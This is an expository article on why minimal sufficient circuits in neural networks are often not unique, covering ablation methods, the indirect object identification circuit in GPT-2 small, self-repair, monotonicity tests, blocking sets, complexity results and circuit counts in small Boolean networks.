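# Non-uniqueness of minimal sufficient component sets in neural networks

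## Circuits, ablation and what it means for a set of components to suffice

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take trained neural networks apart to find out how they compute their outputs. They often propose a circuit, a usually small set of a network's components, as the explanation of one narrow behaviour, such as finishing a certain kind of sentence with the right name. The main evidence for a circuit is that the behaviour survives when researchers disable every other component. Non-uniqueness means that several different sets, sometimes with almost no components in common, can pass this test for the same behaviour in the same network. Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture of today's language models, and much of it concerns one small model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

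### The residual stream and its edges

A transformer receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in the terms that most later work on circuits uses. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's vector. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP block, a small ordinary neural network that transforms the information at a single position. Each head or block computes a result from the sum so far and adds it to the sum. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable continuation.

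Because the stream only accumulates, a head in layer 10 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, with no relay in between. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of the i-th component as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the starting vector and every other term is the output of an earlier component. (Heads in the same layer work in parallel and do not feed one another.) Each term inside the bracket is an edge, a connection by which one component's output reaches a later component, and the edges together form a graph that runs from the input to the logits.

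GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the usual edge count for the model as 32,491, of which 31,320 edges go into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP blocks and 157 into the output. This count treats each head as having three separate inputs, the query, the key and the value. The query and key together determine how much weight the head puts on each earlier token, and the value is the content it carries over. With a single input per head, the total would be 11,611.

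The choice of unit can matter far more than this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks per model in five models of two to four billion parameters, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Even with the coarser units, nobody can test every subset of a whole network. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 10⁴³ subsets.

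### Ablation and the test of sufficiency

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run with a value that lacks the information of interest. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, which is easy to do. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the usual average output as a kind of constant. They also got noisy results from zero ablation. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts.

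Resample ablation (also called interchange ablation or activation patching) replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, usually a corrupted copy of the first with one detail changed so that the right answer changes or disappears. Mean and resample ablation both preserve some information. If a head always outputs a name, and only the choice of name differs between prompts, averaging removes the particular name but keeps the information that a name is coming. The meaning of "everything else switched off" therefore depends on the reference prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores can change considerably with the ablation method.

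Researchers can ablate a whole component, which changes the input to every later component, or a single edge, which changes the input to only one.

The test of sufficiency goes as follows. Choose a set C. Run the network on ordinary prompts, ablate the complement of C (everything in the network outside it), and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For a circuit made of edges, Hanna and colleagues set the input of each component v to

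Σ [ iₑ · zᵤ + (1 − iₑ) · z′ᵤ ]

summed over all edges e that lead from an earlier component u to v. Here iₑ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, zᵤ is the output of u in the present run, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every iₑ at 1 this is the intact network on the ordinary prompt, and with every iₑ at 0 it is the network on the corrupted one. The value zᵤ is not the output u would have in an undisturbed run, because some of u's own inputs may already carry corrupted values.

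A metric then measures the circuit's performance, for instance the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. If the whole network scores b on the ordinary prompts and b′ on the corrupted ones, and the circuit scores m, the normalised faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′). A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that hold 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the performance. The 85% threshold is a choice rather than a property of the network. A set is sufficient only relative to a threshold, a metric, a kind of ablation and a collection of prompts. A minimal set is a sufficient set that has no sufficient proper subset, relative to the same choices.

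Testing necessity requires the opposite experiment, in which one ablates C and leaves the rest alone. If the network has redundancy, a sufficient set need not be necessary. When two sets with no shared components both suffice, ablating one leaves the other in place. One can also test sufficiency by starting from a corrupted run and restoring the clean outputs of the components in C. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends this direction for showing sufficiency and the reverse for showing necessity, and warns that the two are not symmetric. But restored outputs can travel onward through edges outside the circuit, as Miller and colleagues note. Ablating the complement edge by edge confines the signal to the circuit, so it is a stricter test of whether the circuit's edges are enough by themselves.

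### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The field's standard example comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For mean ablation, they averaged activations over prompts that used the same templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information that identifies the answer.

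The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, as do induction heads working with previous token heads. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to turn the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The three name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Eight backup name mover heads mostly copy the name only when the regular name mover heads are removed.

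All MLP blocks stayed intact in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads suffice only when the MLP blocks are left intact.

The negative heads seem counterproductive on this task but make more sense on ordinary text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them there and found that its main effect is to lower the logit of a token that already appeared in the text when earlier components predict it again. Those predictions are often wrong, so suppressing them improves the model's predictions overall.

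### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident while checking that they had missed no name movers. When they knocked out all three they had identified at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. From these heads they kept eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. They report that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, so some members of the best-known circuit in the literature could have been replaced by other heads.

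This compensation is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. But dropout can't be the whole cause, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. In that model, ablating one attention layer increased the contribution of a later one.

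Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3. They found repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was partial and varied widely from prompt to prompt, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling of the residual stream before the logits. On IOI, McDougall and colleagues traced 39% of the repair to the negative heads, which have little left to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary".

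In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish non-uniqueness from self-repair. In self-repair, they say, a backup head takes over only after an ablation, but they argue that several distinct circuits can coexist in the network's normal operation. The distinction is reasonable, but a sufficiency test alone isn't enough to establish it. The test ablates most of the network, so a head that contributes only under ablation may be contributing in the test.

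### Three criteria for one circuit

Because of this redundancy, Wang and colleagues required more of a circuit than sufficiency. In their criteria below, F(C) is the average logit difference when all heads outside C are ablated, M is the whole network, and C ∖ K is C with the set K removed.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For the 26 heads it is 0.46, which means that the circuit keeps 87% of the network's logit difference.
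- Completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small. Circuit and network should stay alike when the same heads go missing from both.
- Minimality: for every head v in C there should be some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large. Each head should make a difference in at least one damaged version of the circuit.

Their toy case shows why the completeness and minimality criteria are needed. Suppose a network runs two identical, disjoint circuits, C₁ and C₂, and joins their results with an OR. C₁ alone is faithful but not complete, because removing K = C₁ from both the circuit and the network leaves the circuit empty while the network still has C₂. The union of C₁ and C₂ passes all three criteria, including minimality, since each component of C₁ becomes essential once C₂ is removed, and vice versa. But C₁ and C₂ are each a minimal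 sufficient set, so their union is not one. The criteria handle redundancy by combining the alternatives into one larger circuit.

The real circuit did worse on completeness than the toy. Checking every K would take exponentially many runs, so Wang and colleagues tested only some. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search found small sets K with gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Since C ∖ K and M ∖ K differ only in heads outside the circuit, heads other than the 26 must strongly affect the logit difference once the heads in K are removed.

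Every head in the 26-head circuit passed the minimality test, though the threshold was low, at 1% of the original logit difference. Backup head 9.0 (layer 9, head 0, counting from zero) passed because removing it lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41 in a circuit that had already lost most of its other name-copying heads. A simpler circuit of 13 of these heads came within 0.1 of the full network's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

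The minimality score therefore tests each member of one given circuit alongside the others. Neither a high nor a low score shows whether a different set of heads would have done as well.

### From "a circuit" to "the circuit"

The subtitle of Wang and colleagues' paper begins "a circuit for indirect object identification" (IOI), but later papers tend to refer to "the" circuit for a task. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automate the search with an algorithm called ACDC. They write of "the IOI circuit" and ask whether a method finds "the subgraph corresponding to the underlying algorithm". Hanna and colleagues report that recent work generally takes a model's circuit for a task to be "the minimal computation subgraph" that behaves faithfully. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues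 (2026) note the same usage and the assumption behind it, that each pairing of model and task has one stable circuit to discover.

Hardly any of these papers argue for that assumption, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits they use as a standard probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. They still graded search methods partly by how many edges of the hand-found circuit each one recovered and how many others it added, so a method that returned a different but equally sufficient circuit would score badly.

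Suppose two groups study the same behaviour in the same network, and each publishes a small set of components that preserves the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Must the two sets be the same? If not, how much can they differ, and what determines which set each group finds? To what extent can either group still claim to have found how the network does the task?

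## When a minimal sufficient set is unique, and when there are many

The two groups can find different sets, even in a simple case. Suppose five attention heads, a, b, c, d and e, contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 to a score. The score is the sum of the contributions, and ablating a head removes its contribution and changes nothing else. The intact network scores 14. A set of heads is sufficient if it scores at least 7, half the total.

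Seven minimal sets meet this standard. The smallest are {a, b} and {a, c}. The others are {a, d, e}, {b, c, d}, {b, c, e}, {b, d, e} and {c, d, e}. The sets {a, b} and {c, d, e} have no heads in common, and neither do {a, c} and {b, d, e}.

Two research groups could easily end up with such a pair, even with the same metric, threshold and ablation. Suppose both try removing the heads one at a time and make a removal permanent whenever the score stays at 7 or above. The group that tries them in the order e, d, c, b, a ends with {a, b}, while the group that goes from a to e ends with {c, d, e}.

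No head in this network is a backup for another. Each contributes the same amount whatever happens to the rest, so non-uniqueness needs neither redundancy nor interaction. The choice exists because a threshold of 7 allows half the score to go missing, and several combinations of heads can supply the other half. A higher threshold leaves less room:

| Threshold | Minimal sets | Smallest sets | Heads in every sufficient set | Score of those heads alone |
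|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 2 (of two heads) | none | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 (of three heads) | none | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 (of three heads) | none | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 (of three heads) | none | 0 |
| 11 | 4 | 4 (of four heads) | a | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 (of four heads) | a, b, c | 10 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 (of five heads) | all five | 14 |

At threshold 10, {a, b, c} is the only smallest set, but three other sets are also minimal, so finding a unique smallest circuit doesn't rule out alternatives. The 85% that Hanna and colleagues asked for is 11.9 here, which rounds up to 12. At that threshold there are two minimal sets, which differ only in whether they include d or e.

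Once the threshold exceeds 7, no two sufficient sets can be disjoint, because two disjoint sets can't both hold more than half of a fixed total. So if two disjoint circuits each recover nearly all of a network's score, the score can't simply be a sum of positive contributions. Either the network has real redundancy, like the OR of two identical circuits, or some components lower the score.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found nearly additive effects and many alternative minimal sets among 12 neurons. However, these were sets whose ablation produces an effect, not sets that preserve a behaviour by themselves.

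### A test for uniqueness

In the example, adding a head never lowers the score, so any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. A network with this property is called monotone, relative to the chosen metric, threshold, ablation and prompts. For monotone networks, testing whether the minimal sufficient set is unique takes little compute.

A component is indispensable if it belongs to every sufficient set. In a monotone network, where adding components to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, we can test whether component i is indispensable by ablating it alone. If the network still performs the task, the remaining components form a sufficient set that lacks i, so i is not indispensable. If the network fails, every smaller set that lacks i fails too, so i is indispensable.

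Let N be the set of all indispensable components. The minimal set is unique exactly when N is sufficient:

- Suppose N is sufficient. Every sufficient set contains N, so a minimal set can't contain anything more than N, and N is the only one.
- Suppose N is not sufficient. Then any minimal set S contains some component i outside N. Since i is not indispensable, some sufficient set lacks it. Trimming that set until nothing more can go gives a minimal set without i, which is therefore different from S.

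In practice the test has three steps:

1. Ablate each component alone, with the rest of the network intact.
2. Collect the components whose loss broke the behaviour.
3. Ablate everything else. If the collected components still produce the behaviour, they are the only minimal set. If they don't, there are at least two.

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 145 tests, far fewer than checking every subset would take. In the five-head example at threshold 12, ablating a, b or c alone breaks the behaviour, and ablating d or e alone doesn't. But a, b and c together score only 10, and adding either d or e reaches the threshold.

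The test removes components from the whole network, whereas checks of minimality remove them from the circuit and so cannot show that it is unique. For example, *ApproxBrain* (2026) examines a published circuit for walking in a simulation of 4,604 neurons, made up of a stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons. Deleting one, two or all three of the interneurons from the circuit made it fail on all 32 versions of the simulation tested. *ApproxBrain* does not claim that the circuit is unique, because there are about 14.8 billion other ways to choose three neurons and it did not try them. If the simulation were monotone, though, three more ablations would settle the question, each deleting one of the interneurons from the full simulation. If walking failed every time, no other minimal set could exist with the same stimulus and motor neurons.

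### Sets whose removal breaks the behaviour

Ablating components one at a time misses those that matter only jointly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study groups of components they call blocking sets. In a monotone network, these are the groups whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. At threshold 12, the minimal blocking sets of the five-head network are {a}, {b}, {c} and {d, e}.

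A circuit in a monotone network is sufficient exactly when it hits every blocking set, meaning that it shares at least one component with each. If a circuit misses a blocking set, it contains only components that remain after that set is removed, and those are not sufficient even together. Conversely, if a circuit is not sufficient, its complement is a blocking set that it misses. Hadad and colleagues use this to prove that the smallest sufficient circuits are the smallest sets that hit every blocking set, and that the smallest blocking sets are the smallest sets that hit every sufficient circuit. The same argument works for minimal sets in general. To hit {a}, {b}, {c} and {d, e}, a circuit needs a, b, c and either d or e, which gives the two minimal sets in the table.

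If every minimal blocking set has a single member, the minimal sufficient set is unique. If some minimal blocking set has k members, there are at least k minimal sufficient sets, because each member belongs to a minimal sufficient set that contains none of the other k − 1.

Chen and colleagues report a case of this kind in GPT-2 small. They removed different combinations of three edges that lead from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output, leaving the rest of the network intact. Removing any one edge left accuracy on IOI at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to between 31.3% and 31.6%. Ablating one edge at a time would therefore make all three look unimportant. But if the network were monotone, every circuit with high accuracy would need at least two of them, and there would be at least three minimal circuits, each lacking a different edge.

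Blocking sets also help find a smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues collected blocking sets of up to three neurons in a 31-neuron classifier of handwritten digits, then computed a smallest set of neurons that includes at least one from each. No valid circuit can be smaller than that set. In some runs, a simple greedy search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no valid circuit was smaller, though there may have been others of the same size.

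### How many minimal sets there can be

One minimal sufficient set can never contain another, since the larger would then have a sufficient proper subset. By Sperner's theorem (1928), n components therefore have at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) minimal sufficient sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k components from n and ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down.

A network with n components has at most C(n, n/2) minimal sufficient sets. The components can be added to an empty network one at a time in n! orders. The sets formed along the way are nested, and no minimal set contains another, so each order forms at most one minimal set. A minimal set with k members is formed in the k!(n − k)! orders that add its members before all the others. This number is smallest when k is n/2, so each minimal set accounts for at least (n/2)! × (n/2)! orders. Dividing n! by this number gives the bound.

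The bound is 10 for five components, 924 for 12, and about 1.5 × 10⁴² for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A network can reach this bound. For example, if the five heads contributed 2.8 each, any three would pass the threshold of 7 and no two would, so all ten triples would be minimal. The unequal heads in the table come fairly close, with eight minimal sets at threshold 8.

The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show how many minimal sets a trained network has or how much they overlap. (Chen and colleagues give a separate counting argument that circuits with low overlap must exist under certain assumptions.) But the bound does show that one successful search could leave many other minimal sets unfound. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore searches for the whole family of minimal circuits rather than a single greedy solution. It relates the problem to prime implicants,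 which in logic are the minimal sets of conditions sufficient to make a formula true.

### A consistency check on disjoint circuits

Suppose A and B are disjoint sets of components, each sufficient for the behaviour in a monotone network. The complement of A contains B, so it also suffices, and ablating A can't break the behaviour. Ablating B can't break it either, because the complement of B contains A. In the five-head network at threshold 7, the remaining heads still score 7 after removing {a, b}.

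Researchers can use this to check any two circuits, A and B, for the same behaviour. If each suffices on its own, but the network fails when either one is removed, then in a monotone network A and B must overlap, and each must need the shared components. B without the shared components lies inside the complement of A, which fails, so B without them fails too. The same argument applies to A. If the circuits don't overlap, or if either still suffices without the shared components, then the network is not monotone and some components in the complements do harm.

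The two IOI sheaves that Chen and colleagues use as their main example raise this question. A sheaf is a circuit that has to work with all other edges set to zero. Sheaf A has 1,158 edges and sheaf B has 1,289. Both choose the right name 100% of the time, and they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. Yet the network without A's edges is right only 46.2% of the time, and without B's edges 45.8%, both a little worse than guessing between the two names.

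The complement of A contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges. If the network is monotone in accuracy, removing the other 96 edges from B must lower its accuracy from 100% to 46.2% or less. The two sheaves would then depend on a small common part and be less independent than their 4.1% overlap suggests. Alternatively, some of the complement's 31,333 edges may interfere with the task, and B may work partly because it leaves them out. Running B without the 96 shared edges would help distinguish these explanations. If it still performed well, interference would be the only explanation left. If it failed, the shared edges would be necessary to B, though there might be interference too.

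Chen and colleagues treat poor performance by a sheaf's complement as a sign that the sheaf is complete, and their search rewards it. The search also penalises overlap with earlier sheaves. These two goals conflict in a monotone network, because two circuits cannot be disjoint if both their complements fail.

### When extra components do harm

Language models are not monotone in general, as the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues shows. The full circuit of 26 heads keeps 87% of the network's logit difference, but a simpler circuit of 13 of those heads keeps at least 97%. At a threshold of 90%, the smaller circuit passes and the full one fails. The added heads include the two negative name movers, which lower the logit difference.

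There is similar evidence for edges. When Chen and colleagues removed their three edges from sheaves they had found earlier, the sheaves averaged 52.3% on IOI. The full network without the same three edges scored 31.2%, although it contains every edge remaining in those sheaves. Neither score would pass a reasonable threshold, but the additional edges clearly lowered the score.

The results for monotone networks can fail when a network has even one harmful head. If we add a head f that contributes −3 to the five-head example, the intact network scores 11. At threshold 7, {a, b} and {c, d, e} are still sufficient and disjoint. But the complement of each now contains f and scores only 4, so neither complement is sufficient.

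The test for uniqueness can go wrong in the same way. At threshold 10, the new network still has the four minimal sets in the table, but the three-step procedure would identify {a, b, c, d, e} as the only one, because removing any one of these components takes the network's score below 10 and the five together score 14. The network without a scores 7 and fails, but {b, c, d, e} scores 10 because it also leaves out f. If removing a component breaks the full network, it no longer follows that every sufficient set contains that component.

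Some of the results, including Sperner's bound, do not require monotonicity. The minimal set is still unique exactly when the components common to all sufficient sets are together sufficient, although single ablations no longer reliably identify those components. A successful ablation is also still informative, because if the network performs well without component i, then some minimal set lacks i, and any minimal set that contains i has at least one alternative.

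This last point applies to IOI, where knocking out all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%. If the MLP blocks are left intact, then at any threshold up to 95%, some minimal set of heads contains no name movers, so a minimal set that does contain one can't be unique.

### Four grades of minimality

Harmful or cancelling components also make it less clear what "minimal" means. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

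- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network computes x₂. A circuit is valid if it also gives x₂ on every input when the nodes outside it are set to 0.

A valid circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it. For example, {v₁, v₆} is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it, even though removing v₆ does not.

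A sufficient set is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal because removing only v₁ changes the output to 0, and removing only v₂ or only v₃ changes it to x₁ ⊕ x₂. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which still computes x₂.

In the rest of this section, a circuit is "minimal" if it is subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is valid. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is minimal because its two nodes together compute x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂, and neither computes x₂ by itself.

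Finally, a circuit is cardinally minimal if no valid circuit in the network has fewer components. Here that circuit is {v₁}.

In the toy network, the single node v₁ and the disjoint pair {v₂, v₄} both compute the function. The other subset-minimal circuits are {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}, which makes five in total, but {v₁} is the unique smallest circuit. The network also fails the consistency check. Removing v₁ makes it output a constant 0, and so does removing v₂ and v₄.

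Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five nodes leaves something uncancelled. Checking nodes one at a time can therefore mislead, since every node here looks essential even though four of the five are unnecessary.

In a monotone network, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. If a smaller subset of the circuit were valid, it would stay valid as components were added back until only one was missing, so removing that one component could not have broken the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that in such a network, a single greedy pass, which tries removing each component once and drops it if the behaviour is preserved, always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Without monotonicity, the greedy search can stop much too early. Hadad and colleagues construct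 networks with any number of cancelling pairs plus one useful node, in which the search keeps every node even though the useful one is sufficient alone.

Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, found the same weakness in the criteria of Wang and colleagues. In their example, node A does the task perfectly and two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. The circuits {A, −1, +1} and {A} both count as faithful, complete and minimal. If the −1 and +1 nodes are merged, the larger circuit is no longer minimal, because the merged node can be removed without hurting performance. So whether a circuit counts as minimal can depend on how finely researchers divide the network into components.

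One response is to choose a test that is monotone by design. Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to stay close to the network for every input in a region, and for every combination of values that the components outside it could take on inputs from that region or a larger one. Adding a component to the circuit then sets it to its true value, which the test already covered, so the addition can't create a new failure. The proof has to assume that any mixture of values from different inputs is possible, which is a strong assumption because the components of a real network usually vary together.

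The approach is also slow. For an image classifier with 72 convolutional filters, finding each circuit with a guarantee over all such replacement values took about 5,400 seconds on average, compared with 0.1 seconds under zero ablation. Only 46% of the zero-ablation circuits met the stricter standard.

### The difficulty of finding and counting minimal circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved how hard several versions of the search are in the worst case. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like a transformer's MLP blocks, and treated each neuron as a component.

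Finding a sufficient circuit of at most a given size for one input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Requiring the circuit to match the network on all inputs makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms for approximating the smallest circuit under all five notions of approximation they considered.

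Counting the minimal circuits for one input is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Blocking sets are not an easy alternative, because finding a small set that contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit is NP-hard.

Quasi-minimal circuits are the exception, because an algorithm can find one for a single input in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the automated search method ACDC is well suited to finding them, since it removes one component at a time and runs in polynomial time. A quasi-minimal circuit may contain many unnecessary components, so two of them can differ without using different mechanisms. Whether an algorithm can efficiently find a minimal circuit of any size is still an open problem in Adolfi and colleagues' general setting, although in a monotone network the greedy pass finds one with one test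 per component.

These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves a related contrast for input features instead of internal components. For a single-layer perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs, checking the k most important features is enough to decide whether any k features fix the output. For multilayer perceptrons, the same question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The five-head network is easy for the same reason as the perceptron, because adding heads in order of contribution, largest first, until the score reaches the threshold always gives a smallest set. This method finds only one set, though, and at threshold 7 there are six other minimal sets.

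## Counting every valid circuit in small Boolean networks

Searching for circuits is hard in the worst case, but a computer can try every circuit in a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and counted the circuits that worked. Their main example is two-input XOR.

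XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is no need to choose a sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also required zero error on all four, whereas the threshold in the five-head example allowed some error.

Méloux and colleagues tested each candidate circuit by keeping some of the network's neurons and edges, deleting the rest, and running what remained as a network of its own. Deleting an edge is equivalent to zero ablation. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which gives 18 edges and 2¹⁸ (262,144) ways to keep or drop them. Eighty-five circuits had zero error.

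They then looked for ways to read each circuit as an arrangement of logic gates such as AND and OR, with every neuron's activations matching its assigned gate. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average. In total, a network with six hidden neurons had about 45,500 explanations that fitted its behaviour perfectly.

### Where the computation sits and what it computes

A circuit explanation identifies which part of the network computes the output and what algorithm that part carries out. Either can be ambiguous even when the other is known. A hand-built XOR network with three hidden neurons illustrates this. Neurons h₁ and h₃ both equal x₁ + x₂, and h₂ is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network computes h₁ + h₃ − 4h₂ and counts any result above 0.5 as a 1.

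| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output | Output without h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Three sets of neurons compute XOR here: {h₁, h₂}, {h₂, h₃} and all three together. The first two are minimal. They carry out the same computation and differ only in which neurons they use.

We can read each neuron in the circuit {h₁, h₂} as a gate by choosing a cut-off and labelling activations above it 1 and those below it 0, or the other way round. With a cut-off between 0 and 1, h₁ is an OR gate. With a cut-off between 1 and 2, it is an AND gate, but then h₁ and h₂ have the same labels when both inputs are 0 as when exactly one is 0, so no gate could compute the right output from them. So h₁ must be OR (or NOR, with the labels swapped), and h₂ must be AND (or NAND).

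If h₁ is OR and h₂ is AND, the output is 1 when h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. The combination h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 never occurs, because h₁ is also 1 whenever both inputs are 1. The output gate could therefore be "h₁ and not h₂" or "h₁ XOR h₂", which differ only on that combination. There are four ways to label the neurons and two possible output gates for each, so the circuit has eight readings.

Adding the redundant neuron h₃ to the circuit multiplies the number of readings by 96, to 768. Either h₁ or h₃ can now be an AND gate as long as the other is OR or NOR, which gives 24 labellings. Only three of the eight possible combinations of labels for the three neurons occur, so the output gate can take either value on the other five, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible output gates.

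Many of these readings hardly differ. For example, calling a neuron NOR instead of OR only renames its values. The average of 535.8 in the trained network may likewise include many variations on a few ideas, so it doesn't imply hundreds of substantially different ways to compute XOR.

Interventions can rule out some readings. If we set h₁ to its value when both inputs are 0, and h₂ to its value when both are 1, the circuit outputs −4, which counts as 0. This result fits "h₁ and not h₂" but rules out "h₁ XOR h₂", which would give 1.

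Méloux and colleagues also tried a strategy that uses such interventions from the start. They chose an algorithm first, proposed places in the network where its intermediate values might be stored, and swapped the activations there between runs on different inputs. If the proposal is right, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. They still found several algorithms that passed this test in the same network, and some that passed in more than one place. The ambiguity therefore doesn't come only from looking for a circuit first and interpreting it afterwards.

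### What the count of 85 includes

Zero error shows only that a circuit is sufficient, and many of the 85 circuits are not minimal, so the count considerably overstates the number of real alternatives. Seven of the 18 edges are enough to build an XOR circuit: four into two neurons of the first layer, two from there into one neuron of the second, and one to the output. If extra edges never did harm, each minimal circuit of that size would be contained in 2¹¹ = 2,048 sufficient circuits, counting itself. Very few minimal circuits could therefore account for a large number of perfect ones.

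The count is also too low because Méloux and colleagues considered only circuits above a sparsity cut-off, which leave out at least a certain share of the network. The search therefore missed any perfect circuit that keeps most of the edges, including the whole network. It probably missed few minimal circuits, since a dense circuit is more likely to contain a smaller one that works.

The XOR network has more than 85 perfect circuits, but not all of them are minimal. The experiment is strong evidence that zero error does not identify a unique circuit, but weaker evidence about how many separate mechanisms the network contains.

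### Wider networks, several tasks and handwritten digits

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Some growth is unavoidable because a wider network has more subsets to try. With two inputs, two hidden layers and one output, going from width two to width five raises the number of edges from 10 to 40, and the number of subsets from about a thousand to about a trillion. The number of interpretations grew much less than the number of subsets, by a factor of about 24,000. A randomly chosen subset may therefore be less likely to work in the wider network, but a researcher who finds one that works has far more alternatives to consider.

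The ambiguity persisted when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several Boolean tasks together, although a network with more to do might be expected to have less spare capacity for alternatives. Varying the training time and the amount of noise did not make explanations unique in general either.

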